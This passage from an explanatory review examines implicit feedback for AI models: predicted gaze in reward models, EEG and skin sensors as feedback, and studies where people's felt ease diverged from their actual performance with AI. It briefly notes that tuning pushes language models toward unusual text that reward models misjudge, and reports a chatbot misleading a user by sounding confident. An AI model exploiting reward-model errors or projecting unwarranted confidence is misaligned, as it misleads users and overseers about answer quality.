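| OASST1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GazeConcat | 68.4% ± 3.9 | 74.7% ± 1.6 | 6.3 |
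| OASST1, Llama-3-8B, GazeConcat | 69.2% ± 4.9 | 74.8% ± 1.3 | 5.6 |
| OASST1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GazeAdd | 70.3% ± 1.3 | 71.9% ± 1.2 | 1.6 |
| OASST1, Llama-3-8B, GazeAdd | 69.3% ± 0.8 | 71.2% ± 1.2 | 1.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B, GazeConcat | 59.5% ± 3.7 | 62.6% ± 1.7 | 3.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B, GazeConcat | 65.7% ± 2.1 | 74.2% ± 0.5 | 8.5 |

On OASST1, the gains are large where the baseline varied widely between seeds and below two points where it varied little. One baseline had a standard deviation of 4.9 points between seeds, nearly as large as the 5.6-point gain over it and larger than the 3.8 points that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues gained over text alone with the same model, predictor and method. Averaged over six runs, that gain is still about 2.7 standard errors, so spreading probably does help here, but partly by preventing bad runs. On UltraFeedback, a much larger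 dataset of about 64,000 examples, the gain was the largest even though the baseline varied only moderately.

The more important limitation is that Lee and colleagues did not train a reward model on the text alone. Their "without spreading" condition is ordinary GazeReward, which also uses gaze, so their results show that blurred gaze does better than sharp gaze, but not whether gaze helps at all.

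Lee and colleagues found that the learned spread somewhat resembled human reading on OASST1 and UltraFeedback, where it was wider to the right, as it is for readers of English. But this resemblance contributes little to the accuracy. On OASST1, a symmetric curve with a single learned width scored 74.2%, against 74.8% for the asymmetric one. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread was wider to the left, and accuracy still rose. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading smooths out isolated errors in the predicted reading times. If so, some of the gain comes from reducing errors that the gaze input introduced.

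### What can predicted gaze add to the text?

A predictor calculates gaze from the text, and the reward model already has the text. Write $f$ for the predictor. For any text,

$$P(\text{preferred} \mid \text{text}, f(\text{text})) = P(\text{preferred} \mid \text{text}).$$

Gaze predicted from a text adds no information to it, so the best possible guess from both is no better than the best possible guess from the text alone. The predictor also cannot detect that the tenant is tired. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* that synthetic gaze does not capture actual human attention.

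If predicted gaze nevertheless improves a reward model, the gain could come from three sources. The first is what the predictor learned from the readers in its training data, such as which words and sentences slow people down. The second is extra capacity. GazeReward adds a small network, and GazeConcat also makes the input longer. Llama and Mistral process text from left to right, so at each word they can use only what came before it. Gaze embeddings are calculated from the whole answer, so placing them at the front gives the reward model a rough preview of the rest, which the text-only baseline doesn't get. The third is regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from memorising chance patterns in its training data. Even meaningless noise in the input can have this effect.

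Only the first of these involves human reading, and the best defence of GazeReward rests on it. The equation above describes a perfect learner, whereas these reward models had about 6,000 training pairs each. A predictor trained on dozens of readers could give the reward model a useful summary that it could in principle work out from the text itself, but only with many more pairs. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), a review, describes precedents in other tasks: a question-answering model that also learned to predict people's reading times, and another that improved when gaze data controlled which words it attended to.

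This is a reasonable defence. If it is right, the advantage over a text-only reward model should shrink as the number of preference pairs grows, because the reward model can then learn the same things from the pairs alone. The UltraFeedback result can't test this because it lacks a text-only baseline.

*OASST-ETC Dataset* offers some evidence on how much the predictor captures. It repeated its comparison of preferred and rejected answers using gaze from the same type of predictor that supplied all five measures for GazeReward. On the unanimous pairs, the difference in total reading time fell from 0.26 standard deviations in the recorded gaze to 0.09 in the predicted gaze, and the difference in number of fixations fell from 0.25 to 0.01. Neither predicted difference was statistically significant. The difference in first fixation duration barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.19, and narrowly missed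 significance. The predictor therefore loses most of the signal in two of the three measures, but its output could still be useful to a reward model, which receives the pattern across all the words and not only the average.

Four controls would show where the gain comes from. In each, researchers would keep everything in GazeReward the same except the numbers that go into the small network:

| Replace the predicted gaze with | What it would mean if accuracy stayed as high |
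|---|---|
| Random numbers with the same average and spread | The gain comes from extra capacity or regularisation |
| Shuffled gaze, meaning the gaze predicted for some other answer of similar length | Realistic gaze patterns may help, but they need not match the text |
| The length and frequency of each word | The predictor offers nothing beyond two facts that a few lines of code can look up |
| Gaze recorded from a different person reading the same answer | Gaze helps by showing how people in general read the text, not by showing how this annotator did |

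The third control is worth running because reading measures correlate with word length. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, the correlation between a word's length and its total reading time was 0.43. The fourth needs a comparison with gaze recorded from the person who made the choice, because only that gaze could contain information about her own state. If it predicted her choice better than a stranger's gaze did, that would be the first good reason to track annotators' eye movements.

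Neither Lopez-Cardona and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues ran any of these controls. The first two controls would take no more resources than the original experiments. Until somebody runs them, the gains are stronger evidence that the extra input helps than that gaze itself helps. The response-time test by Kaufmann and colleagues shows why such controls matter, because random rankings did almost as well as real ones.

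### A shuffled control from visual reasoning

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) included a shuffled control, though for pictures and not for preferences. The researchers recorded 7,109 trials in which people answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched for something in a picture. A large model then received each picture, question and list of fixations, and wrote out reasoning in which every step referred to a location in the picture. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on these examples and tested it on new pictures without gaze data.

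In one version, the large model had to write a step for every fixation. The smaller model trained on its output answered 55.9% of the test questions correctly. When the researchers swapped the lists of fixations between examples, so that each example had the gaze data from a different picture and question, the smaller model answered 55.8% correctly.

Training with the correct gaze taught the model to point to where people look, but this made no difference to how often it was right. The researchers measured how well the locations in the model's reasoning predicted where people had looked, compared with a uniform guess. With the correct gaze, the score was 1.04 bits per fixation, meaning that the model's locations gave the human fixations about twice the probability that a uniform guess did. With swapped gaze, the score was 0.01 bits.

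Both versions did much worse than a model trained in the same way without gaze, which scored 64.2%. Gaze worked best when the large model could treat the fixations as suggestions, leaving some out and adding other locations. That version scored 65.3%, but after further training by reinforcement learning, it and the no-gaze version both scored 68.8%. The locations in its reasoning were still on or near the right object more often, 84.1% of the time compared with 79.8% for the no-gaze version.

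Sarch and colleagues ran the shuffled control only for the version that had to explain every fixation, where gaze hurt performance, so it is unknown whether shuffled suggestions would also have scored 65.3%. Their result still shows that a model can learn real human gaze thoroughly without becoming more accurate, and that researchers can't tell whether gaze has helped without a control of this kind. Their task involved no reward model, however, so the result can't show that GazeReward's gains are spurious.

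### Has anyone tuned a language model with gaze?

The studies of GazeReward and of the version by Lee and colleagues evaluate only the reward model. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list tuning a language model with GazeReward, or using it to select answers, as future work. A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee better answers, because tuning pushes a language model towards unusual text, which the reward model may score wrongly.

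Three other projects have used gaze more directly in tuning. In the earliest, *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking feedback with direct preference optimization to make a language model write text with a chosen sentiment. They concluded that the feedback can be a valuable signal for tuning. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues object that the method is specific to one task and dataset, and that its way of ranking texts leaves much of the gaze data unused.

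In *AlEYEgnment*, Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025) keep the standard preference pairs but add a gaze-based term to the direct preference optimization loss, to give the model finer information than a choice between two texts. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the task as judging whether sentences are linguistically acceptable, which is very different from answering a tenant's question.

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin presented the third project, *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, at a language-processing conference in 2025. They also used synthetic gaze. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, gaze features made alignment more efficient while performance stayed the same. This claim is more modest than GazeReward's and more plausible, since a summary of how people read could well speed up learning even if it contains nothing new. Faster training would help a developer, but it wouldn't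 improve the answers the tenant gets.

None of these projects appears to have asked people whether the tuned model's answers were better, easier to read or more useful than those of a model tuned without gaze data. So there is no evidence yet that users would notice the difference.

### What recorded gaze shows while people choose

The study by Papadopoulos and colleagues is a better guide to what real eye movements could contribute, although it used images and did not tune a model. Thirty people each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images, shown side by side under a text prompt. For each pair, they picked one image and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, which gave 1,800 choices in all.

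At first, people looked at both images about equally. In the last second before choosing, their gaze moved towards the one they were about to pick, and at the moment of choice they were looking at it about 80% of the time. The last image they looked at predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, but this has little practical use, because the person clicks on their choice a moment later. Excluding that last look, gaze measures predicted the choice with 68% accuracy, which the researchers agree is too weak to replace asking people which image they prefer.

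Gaze was more useful for separating high-confidence choices from the rest, which the click doesn't reveal. Always giving the more common answer scores 55.0% on this task. Response time scored 58.1%, and the number of times people looked back and forth between the two images scored 66.1%. The full set of gaze measures scored 62.4%, lower than this count alone. The count doesn't just reflect how long people took, because those with low confidence also switched between images more often per second (0.38 times against 0.31).

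Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using the count to give confident choices more weight in training, or to send doubtful ones to a second annotator. This avoids the objection to synthetic gaze, because the signal comes from the person who made the choice and can differ between two people judging the same pair. The method may not transfer easily to text. Someone can compare two pictures at a glance, but the tenant can't compare three lines of text with two screens of it that way, and each switch between them takes time and makes her lose her place.

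A long look also means different things in the two settings. People spent slightly longer on the images they chose (2.30 seconds against 2.13), whereas the readers in *OASST-ETC Dataset* spent longer per word on the answers that the original annotators had rejected. A developer therefore needs to find out what attention means for a task before rewarding or penalising it.

Gaze may also mean different things for different people. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* describes a dataset of 1,336 questions from 59 online workers, along with their mouse movements and their gaze, tracked by ordinary webcams, as they read a chatbot's answers. The workers looked at the answers in very different ways, which a predictor that outputs the same pattern for every reader can't capture. A dataset like this could supply the recorded gaze that the controls for GazeReward need, without a laboratory.

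## Using brain and body signals as feedback

Eye movements alone can't show whether the ambiguous clause worried the tenant or bored her. Sensors on the scalp, skin and wrist might distinguish worry from boredom without interrupting her with a question. Researchers have used such sensors to revise a model's output, reward a robot and decide when to offer help. None of the experiments below tested whether asking people would have been enough.

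### What the sensors record

EEG measures the small voltages produced when large groups of brain cells are active together. It can follow changes within milliseconds, but blinking or clenching the jaw produces larger voltages than the brain does. Skin conductance rises as the sweat glands become more active. The nerves that control these glands belong to the system that prepares the body for action, so skin conductance responds to excitement as well as fear.

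A wristband usually measures the pulse by shining light into the skin, and software works out the heart rate and how much the time between beats varies. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) points out that heart measures typically need more than a minute of recording to reflect mental effort, so they can't show how much effort a single sentence took. Pupils widen when a task gets harder, but they react much more to changes in screen brightness.

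Each of these signals can accompany different feelings. Suppose the tenant's skin conductance jumps and her pulse rises from 65 to 80 as she reads "two months". She may be alarmed at the extra rent or relieved that it isn't three months, or she may have just got up to fetch the lease. Researchers often describe emotions by arousal (how activated a person is) and valence (how pleasant the feeling is). Alarm and relief can both come with high arousal, but they have opposite valence.

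The same state also produces different signals in different people. In *Generalised machine learning models outperform personalised models for cognitive load classification*, Anders, Bhaduri and Arnrich (2025) calculated 754 features from brain, skin and pulse recordings. Across their ten participants, the average correlation between a feature and reported workload was rarely above 0.08. Within one person, the best features reached correlations of 0.20 to 0.24, but which features were best varied from person to person.

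### How accurately can a model infer workload or emotion?

Models that combine many weak features do better. In a study by Anders and colleagues, participants wore an EEG headband and a research wristband for about eight hours each, half in an office and half wherever they chose. They relaxed, took attention and memory tests, and read and summarised scientific papers and short stories, rating their mental workload after each activity. The researchers cut the recordings into one-minute pieces and trained standard models to predict the ratings.

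The results are F1 scores, which combine the proportion of a model's detections that are correct with the proportion of real cases it detects. A perfect model scores 1. The general models were tested on a person whose data was not used to train them, while the personal models were each trained and tested on one person's data.

| Levels of workload | Guessing, if all levels are equally common | General models, lowest to highest | Personal models, lowest to highest |
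|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.91 | 0.38 to 0.92 |
| Three | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.77 | 0.21 to 0.64 |
| Five | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.54 | 0.15 to 0.72 |

The general models' scores varied widely, and their averages were much lower than their best scores of 0.91, 0.77 and 0.54. When the models were also given the person's activity, the general ones averaged 0.72, 0.45 and 0.34, and the researchers say this information helped only slightly, if at all. They also chose the features using everyone's data, including data from the people they tested on, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. The paper's title favours general models, but when the best scores are compared, those models did better only with three levels.

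A model can also score well here without detecting workload. Every minute of an activity got the same rating, so a model that can tell relaxing from reading will often be right. It might still fail to tell a hard page from an easy one, which is the distinction a chatbot developer needs.

In other studies, results varied widely from person to person. *Tracking of Mental Workload with a Mobile EEG Sensor* (2021) reports an average accuracy of 81% on people left out of the training data, with a range from 61% to 96%. Calibrating the model to each person helped, and recalibrating it for each session appeared to help more. *A Comparison of Personalized and Generalized Approaches to Emotion Recognition* (2024) also found that personal models did better, and cites a study in which they scored 95.2% at telling stress from no stress, while general models scored 42.5%, which is worse than chance. The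 personal models' scores may be too high, however, if the test data came from the same session as the training data, with the same room temperature and sensor position.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of load. *Exploring cognitive load in anatomy education* (2026) used light to measure changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain while students learned from virtual reality or flat displays. Its models reached an F1 of 0.91 for extraneous load, the part that a chatbot can reduce, but 0.63 for intrinsic load and 0.60 for the total. The result for extraneous load is encouraging, but differences between chatbot answers may be harder to detect because they are much smaller than the difference between virtual reality and a flat display.

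For emotion, the widest comparison is Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FEEL*, who tested 16 types of model on 19 public datasets of skin conductance and pulse. Each model had to sort recordings into high or low arousal, and into positive or negative valence. The table gives the best F1 from skin conductance alone for six of the datasets:

| Dataset | People and setting | Arousal | Valence |
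|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 15, laboratory stress test, videos and meditation | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ForDigitStress | 38, digital job interviews | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| NURSE | 15, hospital work | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Dapper | 88, five days of daily life | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| LAUREATE | 44, thirteen weeks at university | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| ADARP | 11, diary study of people with alcohol use disorder | 0.83 | 0.30 |

Signals recorded in daily life can still be useful, but the results are much less predictable. With four classes that combine arousal and valence, the best score ranged from 0.27 on ADARP to 0.99 on WESAD. These scores are optimistic because each is the best of many attempts on the same dataset. WESAD's activities are also so different that a model could do well by recognising the activity rather than the emotion. Most daily-life recordings were split into hour-long segments, which are far too coarse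 to show a reaction to one answer.

Singh and colleagues then trained models on some datasets and tested them on others. When the training and test data both came from daily life, the best F1 was 0.49. Models trained on daily-life data scored higher on laboratory data, at up to 0.79, which seems odd. This may be partly because the researchers tried only two types of model when training and testing in the same setting, but reported the best of several types when the settings differed.

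The source of the labels also mattered. Some datasets take the label from the task, so everyone in a stress test is labelled as stressed. Models trained on these datasets scored at most 0.63 on datasets where people had reported their own feelings. Developers buying emotion-recognition software should therefore ask how its training data was labelled, because a model that can recognise a stress test may be poor at recognising how people feel.

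### Revising an image when a person seems dissatisfied

A simpler goal is to detect whether someone is satisfied with a model's latest output. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, built the Brain-LLM Interface Dataset (BLID) for this purpose. Their intended users are people who can't easily speak or type, for instance because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles.

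The participants were ten healthy people with an average age of 21.5. Each wore a 64-channel EEG cap and judged 130 images a model had generated from text prompts. For each image, the participant read the prompt for five seconds, saw it with the image for three, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The participant then judged the same image again, and the researchers discarded the trial if the two ratings differed. The researchers kept at most 50 "satisfied" and 50 "unsatisfied" trials per person.

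The best decoder used two seconds of EEG, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, and was right 80.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. An older method based on hand-picked features reached 77.9%, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on the large pretrained EEG model.

The 80.7% figure probably overestimates accuracy in ordinary use. The researchers discarded inconsistent ratings, which removed the doubtful cases that a real system would have to handle. They also don't state how they divided people between training and test data. An appendix says that accuracy is still limited without calibration for each person, which suggests that the decoder was trained on other trials from the people it was tested on. And if everyone judged the same images, as seems likely, the decoder may have learned to recognise images that most people disliked.

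Zhang and colleagues checked that the decoder wasn't just detecting the hand movement. Accuracy peaked one to two seconds before the press. Removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas affected accuracy least, while removing those at the front affected it most, lowering it to 75.9%. They attribute this to the frontal brain areas involved in judgement, but the front electrodes are also the closest to the eyes. The paper describes filtering the signal by frequency but not removing signals from eye movements, and people may well move their eyes differently when looking at a faulty image.

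They then used the decoder in a loop:

1. An image generator makes an image from the user's prompt.
2. The user looks at it, and the decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied.
3. If the probability is at least 50%, the loop stops and keeps the image.
4. Otherwise, a second model compares the image with the original prompt, looks for faults and rewrites the prompt.
5. The generator makes a new image, and the loop repeats, with at most five revisions.

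The loop doesn't change any model weights, so nothing learned from one image carries over to the next. Because the brain signal provides only a yes or no, the second model has to work out what is wrong by itself.

Five people rated the images before and after the loop, for seven image generators. Here are four of them:

| Image generator | Satisfactory at first | Satisfactory after the loop | Average rating out of 5, before and after |
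|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 27.6% | 2.56, 3.08 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39.0% | 80.5% | 3.31, 4.01 |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.8% | 92.4% | 3.67, 4.16 |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.1% | 95.2% | 4.13, 4.23 |

Across all seven, the share of satisfactory images rose by 11 to 41 percentage points. The last row is hard to explain because the share rose by 37 points but the average rating hardly changed.

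These gains compare the first image with the last, so they don't show what the EEG contributed. The second model might improve the image each time it runs, in which case the developer could run it five times without the EEG cap. Or the EEG might help by stopping the loop at a good image. Suppose rewriting the prompt never helps, and every new image has a 60% chance of satisfying the user. A decoder that is right 80% of the time would still raise the final success rate to about 85%, because it rejects most of the bad images. A button for accepting or rejecting each image would raise it to over 99%.

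Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady improvement over five rounds shows that the EEG guided the model. But the second model sees the latest image each time, so the results could improve steadily without any brain signal. Adding two groups would show whether the EEG guided the model, one in which the system revises just as often but ignores the EEG, and one in which people press a button.

The experiment is also weak evidence about text. People can take in an image in three seconds, and they judge it at a fairly clear moment. The tenant spends fifteen minutes on her answers and may like one paragraph and dislike the next, so it isn't obvious which two seconds a decoder should use.

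### Error signals as rewards for robots

The idea of using brain signals as feedback is older than chatbots. When people notice a mistake, their EEG often shows a characteristic response, called an error-related potential, within a fraction of a second. Researchers have used this response to correct robots and to train programs that play simple games. It appears without deliberate effort, and researchers know where to look for it in the recording because they know when the robot made the wrong move.

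In the robot experiment described in the first section, the learner with brain signals was compared only with one given sparse rewards. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) adds a harder comparison, with a learner given dense rewards. A simulated arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting nearby objects. With sparse rewards, it received points only for finishing and lost points for collisions. With dense rewards, it was also scored on how closely it followed an ideal path. In the third version, a decoder estimated the probability $p$ that a person had perceived an error, and the arm received $1-p$ on top of the rewards for the task.

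Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with brain signals, 54% with dense rewards and none with sparse rewards. The 15-point gap between brain signals and dense rewards is not small, although Kim and colleagues call the two methods comparable. The result does confirm that an imperfect decoder, typically 70% to 90% accurate here, can help when there is little else to learn from.

However, the researchers used EEG from 12 people who had watched a real robot in another experiment and replayed it during the simulation, so nobody watched the simulated arm. The simulation presumably had to identify the arm's errors before it could replay a matching recording. If so, the information about what was wrong came from the simulation, and the experiment tests how much noise the learner can tolerate, not whether people can teach a robot something its programmers didn't know.

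A more basic limitation of error signals for chatbots is that the person has to notice the error. The tenant never noticed that the long answer was worded too confidently, so her brain would have produced no error response. Training a model on these signals would discourage only the mistakes that readers notice.

### Offering help when a sensor detects difficulty

Liu and colleagues used sensors to offer people live help during a survey. Thirty-two people recruited through a university answered multiple-choice general knowledge questions. Electrodes on two fingers recorded skin conductance, and the web page recorded mouse movements. When the system classified someone as struggling, it offered help. People who accepted the offer selected the words they didn't understand, and a small language model explained them.

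The system estimated the person's load in two ways. One estimate used the change in skin conductance since the start of the question, and the other used hesitations and changes of direction in mouse movements. Both also took into account whether the question was easy or hard. The system offered help if the higher estimate was above a threshold, which started at 12 and changed after every question.

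The experiment compared three ways of moving the threshold. In the aligned version, a wrong answer without help lowered it by 4, from 12 to 8, so that the next offer came sooner. If the person declined help and answered correctly, it went up by 4. The misaligned version reversed these rules, so a wrong answer raised the threshold to 16 and made help less likely. The third version moved it at random. Everyone tried all three in random order, with 20 questions in each:

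| | Aligned | Random | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Offers of help, out of 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Offers accepted | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Agreement with people's own view of whether they needed help | 61% | 48% | 43% |
| Needs for help that the system missed | 21% | 43% | 44% |

People also reported less effort with the aligned version and rated it as more efficient, dependable and benevolent. The paper's headline gain of 21 points is the difference between the 62% people scored with this version and the 41% they scored in an opening block used to calibrate the system. That block always came first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The gain over random timing, which is the fairer comparison, was seven points, or between one and two questions out of 20.

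The gain may not be due to timing either, because the aligned version made about three more offers than the random one, and people accepted three more. The difference in offers was not statistically significant, but a study of 32 people could easily miss a real difference of that size. A system that offered help with every question would have been a useful comparison, because it would reach everyone who needed help.

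The study can't show what the sensors contributed, because all three versions used the same ones. The versions differed only in how the threshold moved, which depended on whether people accepted help and answered correctly. A chatbot usually has neither an answer key for its users' questions nor advance information about which ones they will find hard. The 61% agreement may also be too high, because people said whether they had needed help after they had attempted the question, and someone who had just accepted an explanation was likely to say yes.

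Thirty of the 32 participants said in interviews that the offers did not disrupt them. A few had begun to rely on the system. One kept waiting for help that never appeared, and another said they were frustrated for the same reason. Liu and colleagues warn that well-timed help could make people less willing to work things out for themselves, an effect that measuring accuracy during the survey would not detect.

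### Brain activity as an evaluation measure

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used EEG to compare 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tools, over three sessions. They didn't feed the signals back to the model. The estimated connections between brain areas were strongest in those who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched between ChatGPT and writing unaided. Former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than people who had practised without it, and the researchers suggest that relying on the tool builds up a "cognitive debt".

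In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues recommend more cautious conclusions. They criticise the small sample and the EEG analysis, and say that inconsistent reporting and missing details make the work hard to reproduce. The fourth session is particularly weak evidence of lasting harm, because it compares people writing unaided for the first time in the study with people who had already done so three times.

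Even a flawless recording would not show whether weaker connectivity is bad. A developer trying to reduce workload could call the same result a success, since people finished their essays with less effort. A simpler test in the study, which requires no brain recording, is more informative. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. This shows directly that they had taken in less of what they submitted.

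### What to check before buying sensors

A team should first work out how much calibration a decoder needs. Few people will bother with one that needs an hour of labelled data from each user, and even fewer will if it needs new data every session. The team should test the decoder on people who contributed nothing to the training data and report the worst results along with the average. For someone at the bottom of the 61% to 96% range, the decoder would be barely better than guessing.

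Movement can spoil a signal that worked in the laboratory. Liu and colleagues put the electrodes on the hand that wasn't using the mouse, but a chatbot user types with both hands. Speaking and frowning disturb EEG recordings, and walking raises the pulse. The team should record people doing what users will do, and measure how much of the data is usable.

**Individual baselines** drift as a room warms up or a person tires, so they need more than one resting measurement. If users always try the new chatbot second, the decoder's output could reflect an hour's drift rather than an effect of the chatbot. Varying the order reduces this risk, as it does with questionnaires.

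The team should also test the decoder at a realistic rate of dissatisfaction. In BLID, half the trials the researchers kept were unsatisfactory. If a chatbot's users dislike only ten answers in 100, a decoder that is right 80% of the time for both liked and disliked answers will catch eight of the ten, but it will also flag 18 of the 90 that users liked. More than two thirds of the revisions would then replace an answer the user liked.

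The most important check is whether a sensor is more useful than simply asking the user. Anders and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all judged their systems by how well they predicted what people said. A sensor can't beat asking on that test, because people's answers are the standard. It could only be more useful by predicting something else, such as whether a user will act on a wrong answer.

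A team could run a small pilot study on borrowed equipment to find out whether sensors are worth buying. The team would train one predictor on the text, the response time and the answer to a single question such as "How sure are you?", and a second on the same data plus the sensor data. If the second did no better on new people, there would be no reason to buy the sensors.

The case for sensors is much stronger when people can't answer questions, such as the ALS patients Zhang and colleagues hope to help. For these users, 80% accuracy might be worth a long calibration. But a decoder trained on healthy people in their early twenties may not work for them, so the pilot would need to include such patients.

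## Evaluating a model by how people feel and how well they do

A questionnaire or a sensor can show a developer that the tenant found one chatbot less tiring than another, but not whether she will give the right notice. Scoring the chatbot's answers against an answer key doesn't show what she understood or did. Several experiments have recorded both how people felt about their work and how well it went. The two measures often disagreed, and in some cases one improved while the other got worse.

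### Developers who felt faster and were slower

The best-known case is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 programmers in the study listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the Claude models of early 2025.

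The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119, whereas the programmers' later estimate implies about 80. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

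The programmers were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They could tell a long task from a short one because they had done hundreds of both. But programmers rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they had little experience comparing the two. A user who rates how much time a chatbot saved her has the same problem.

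Some objections to the trial are fair. The programmers knew when they were using AI, and several said being in an experiment led them to overuse it. They also reported their own times, although screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, along with large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. Leaving out such tasks limits how far the 19% slowdown applies to programming as a whole. It does less to explain the gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured slowdown, because they were estimating AI's effect on the tasks they had submitted.

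The programmers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. One told Becker and colleagues that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If a workload questionnaire after each task had shown lower scores with AI, the easier work might have justified the extra time. Without those scores, we can't tell how much the programmers were enjoying easier work and how much they were wrong about the time.

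The 19% figure is now out of date for AI coding tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers using newer tools. The ten who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR believes that programmers probably do work faster with AI now, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had withheld tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and some programmers refused to take part. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. The time measurements had also become less reliable, because people worked on something else while an AI agent finished the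 task.

People have meanwhile become much more enthusiastic in their self-reports. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, and METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind. If so, the ratings partly reflect what people have read about AI.

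### Good advice that people could not use

A developer who tests a model alone may wrongly assume that its users will do equally well. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three chatbots or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Doctors had written the correct answers in advance.

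The models knew much more than their users ended up knowing:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from what people told the models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out important information. More was lost when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39% were correct, so people were hardly any better than the models at sorting good suggestions from bad. The control group's odds of naming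 a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and only about 43% of all answers were right.

Participants filled in a survey about their experience, but the main results concern accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether people felt well advised. Its lesson is that the actual quality of a chatbot that advises people should be measured by the decisions they make. A lease chatbot could answer every question on a legal benchmark correctly, and tenants could still give the wrong notice because they forgot to mention a clause or picked the wrong one of three suggestions. When Bean and colleagues asked people to justify their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which also misled the tenant.

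The conversations date from 2024, and today's models may ask better questions. The researchers are unsure whether better models would lead to better decisions or only widen the gap between model and user.

### Feeling of learning and test scores

The clearest evidence that ease can mislead people comes from a physics course that didn't involve AI. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) studied about 150 students at Harvard. In one class, half listened to a polished lecture while the other half worked through the same material in small groups. They swapped in the next class. After each class, they rated how much they felt they had learned and took a test.

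Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test after group work, but rated their learning about half a standard deviation higher after the lecture. Every student experienced both methods, so differences in how people use rating scales can't explain this mismatch. The researchers think students mistake the ease of following a fluent lecture for learning, and take the struggle of working things out as a sign that they are failing. A chatbot can produce an equally fluent explanation whenever a student asks.

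In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practise mathematics and then take an exam on the same material without help. They randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat with GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers, and with solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers.

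| | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had not learned less |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | They had done better on the exam |

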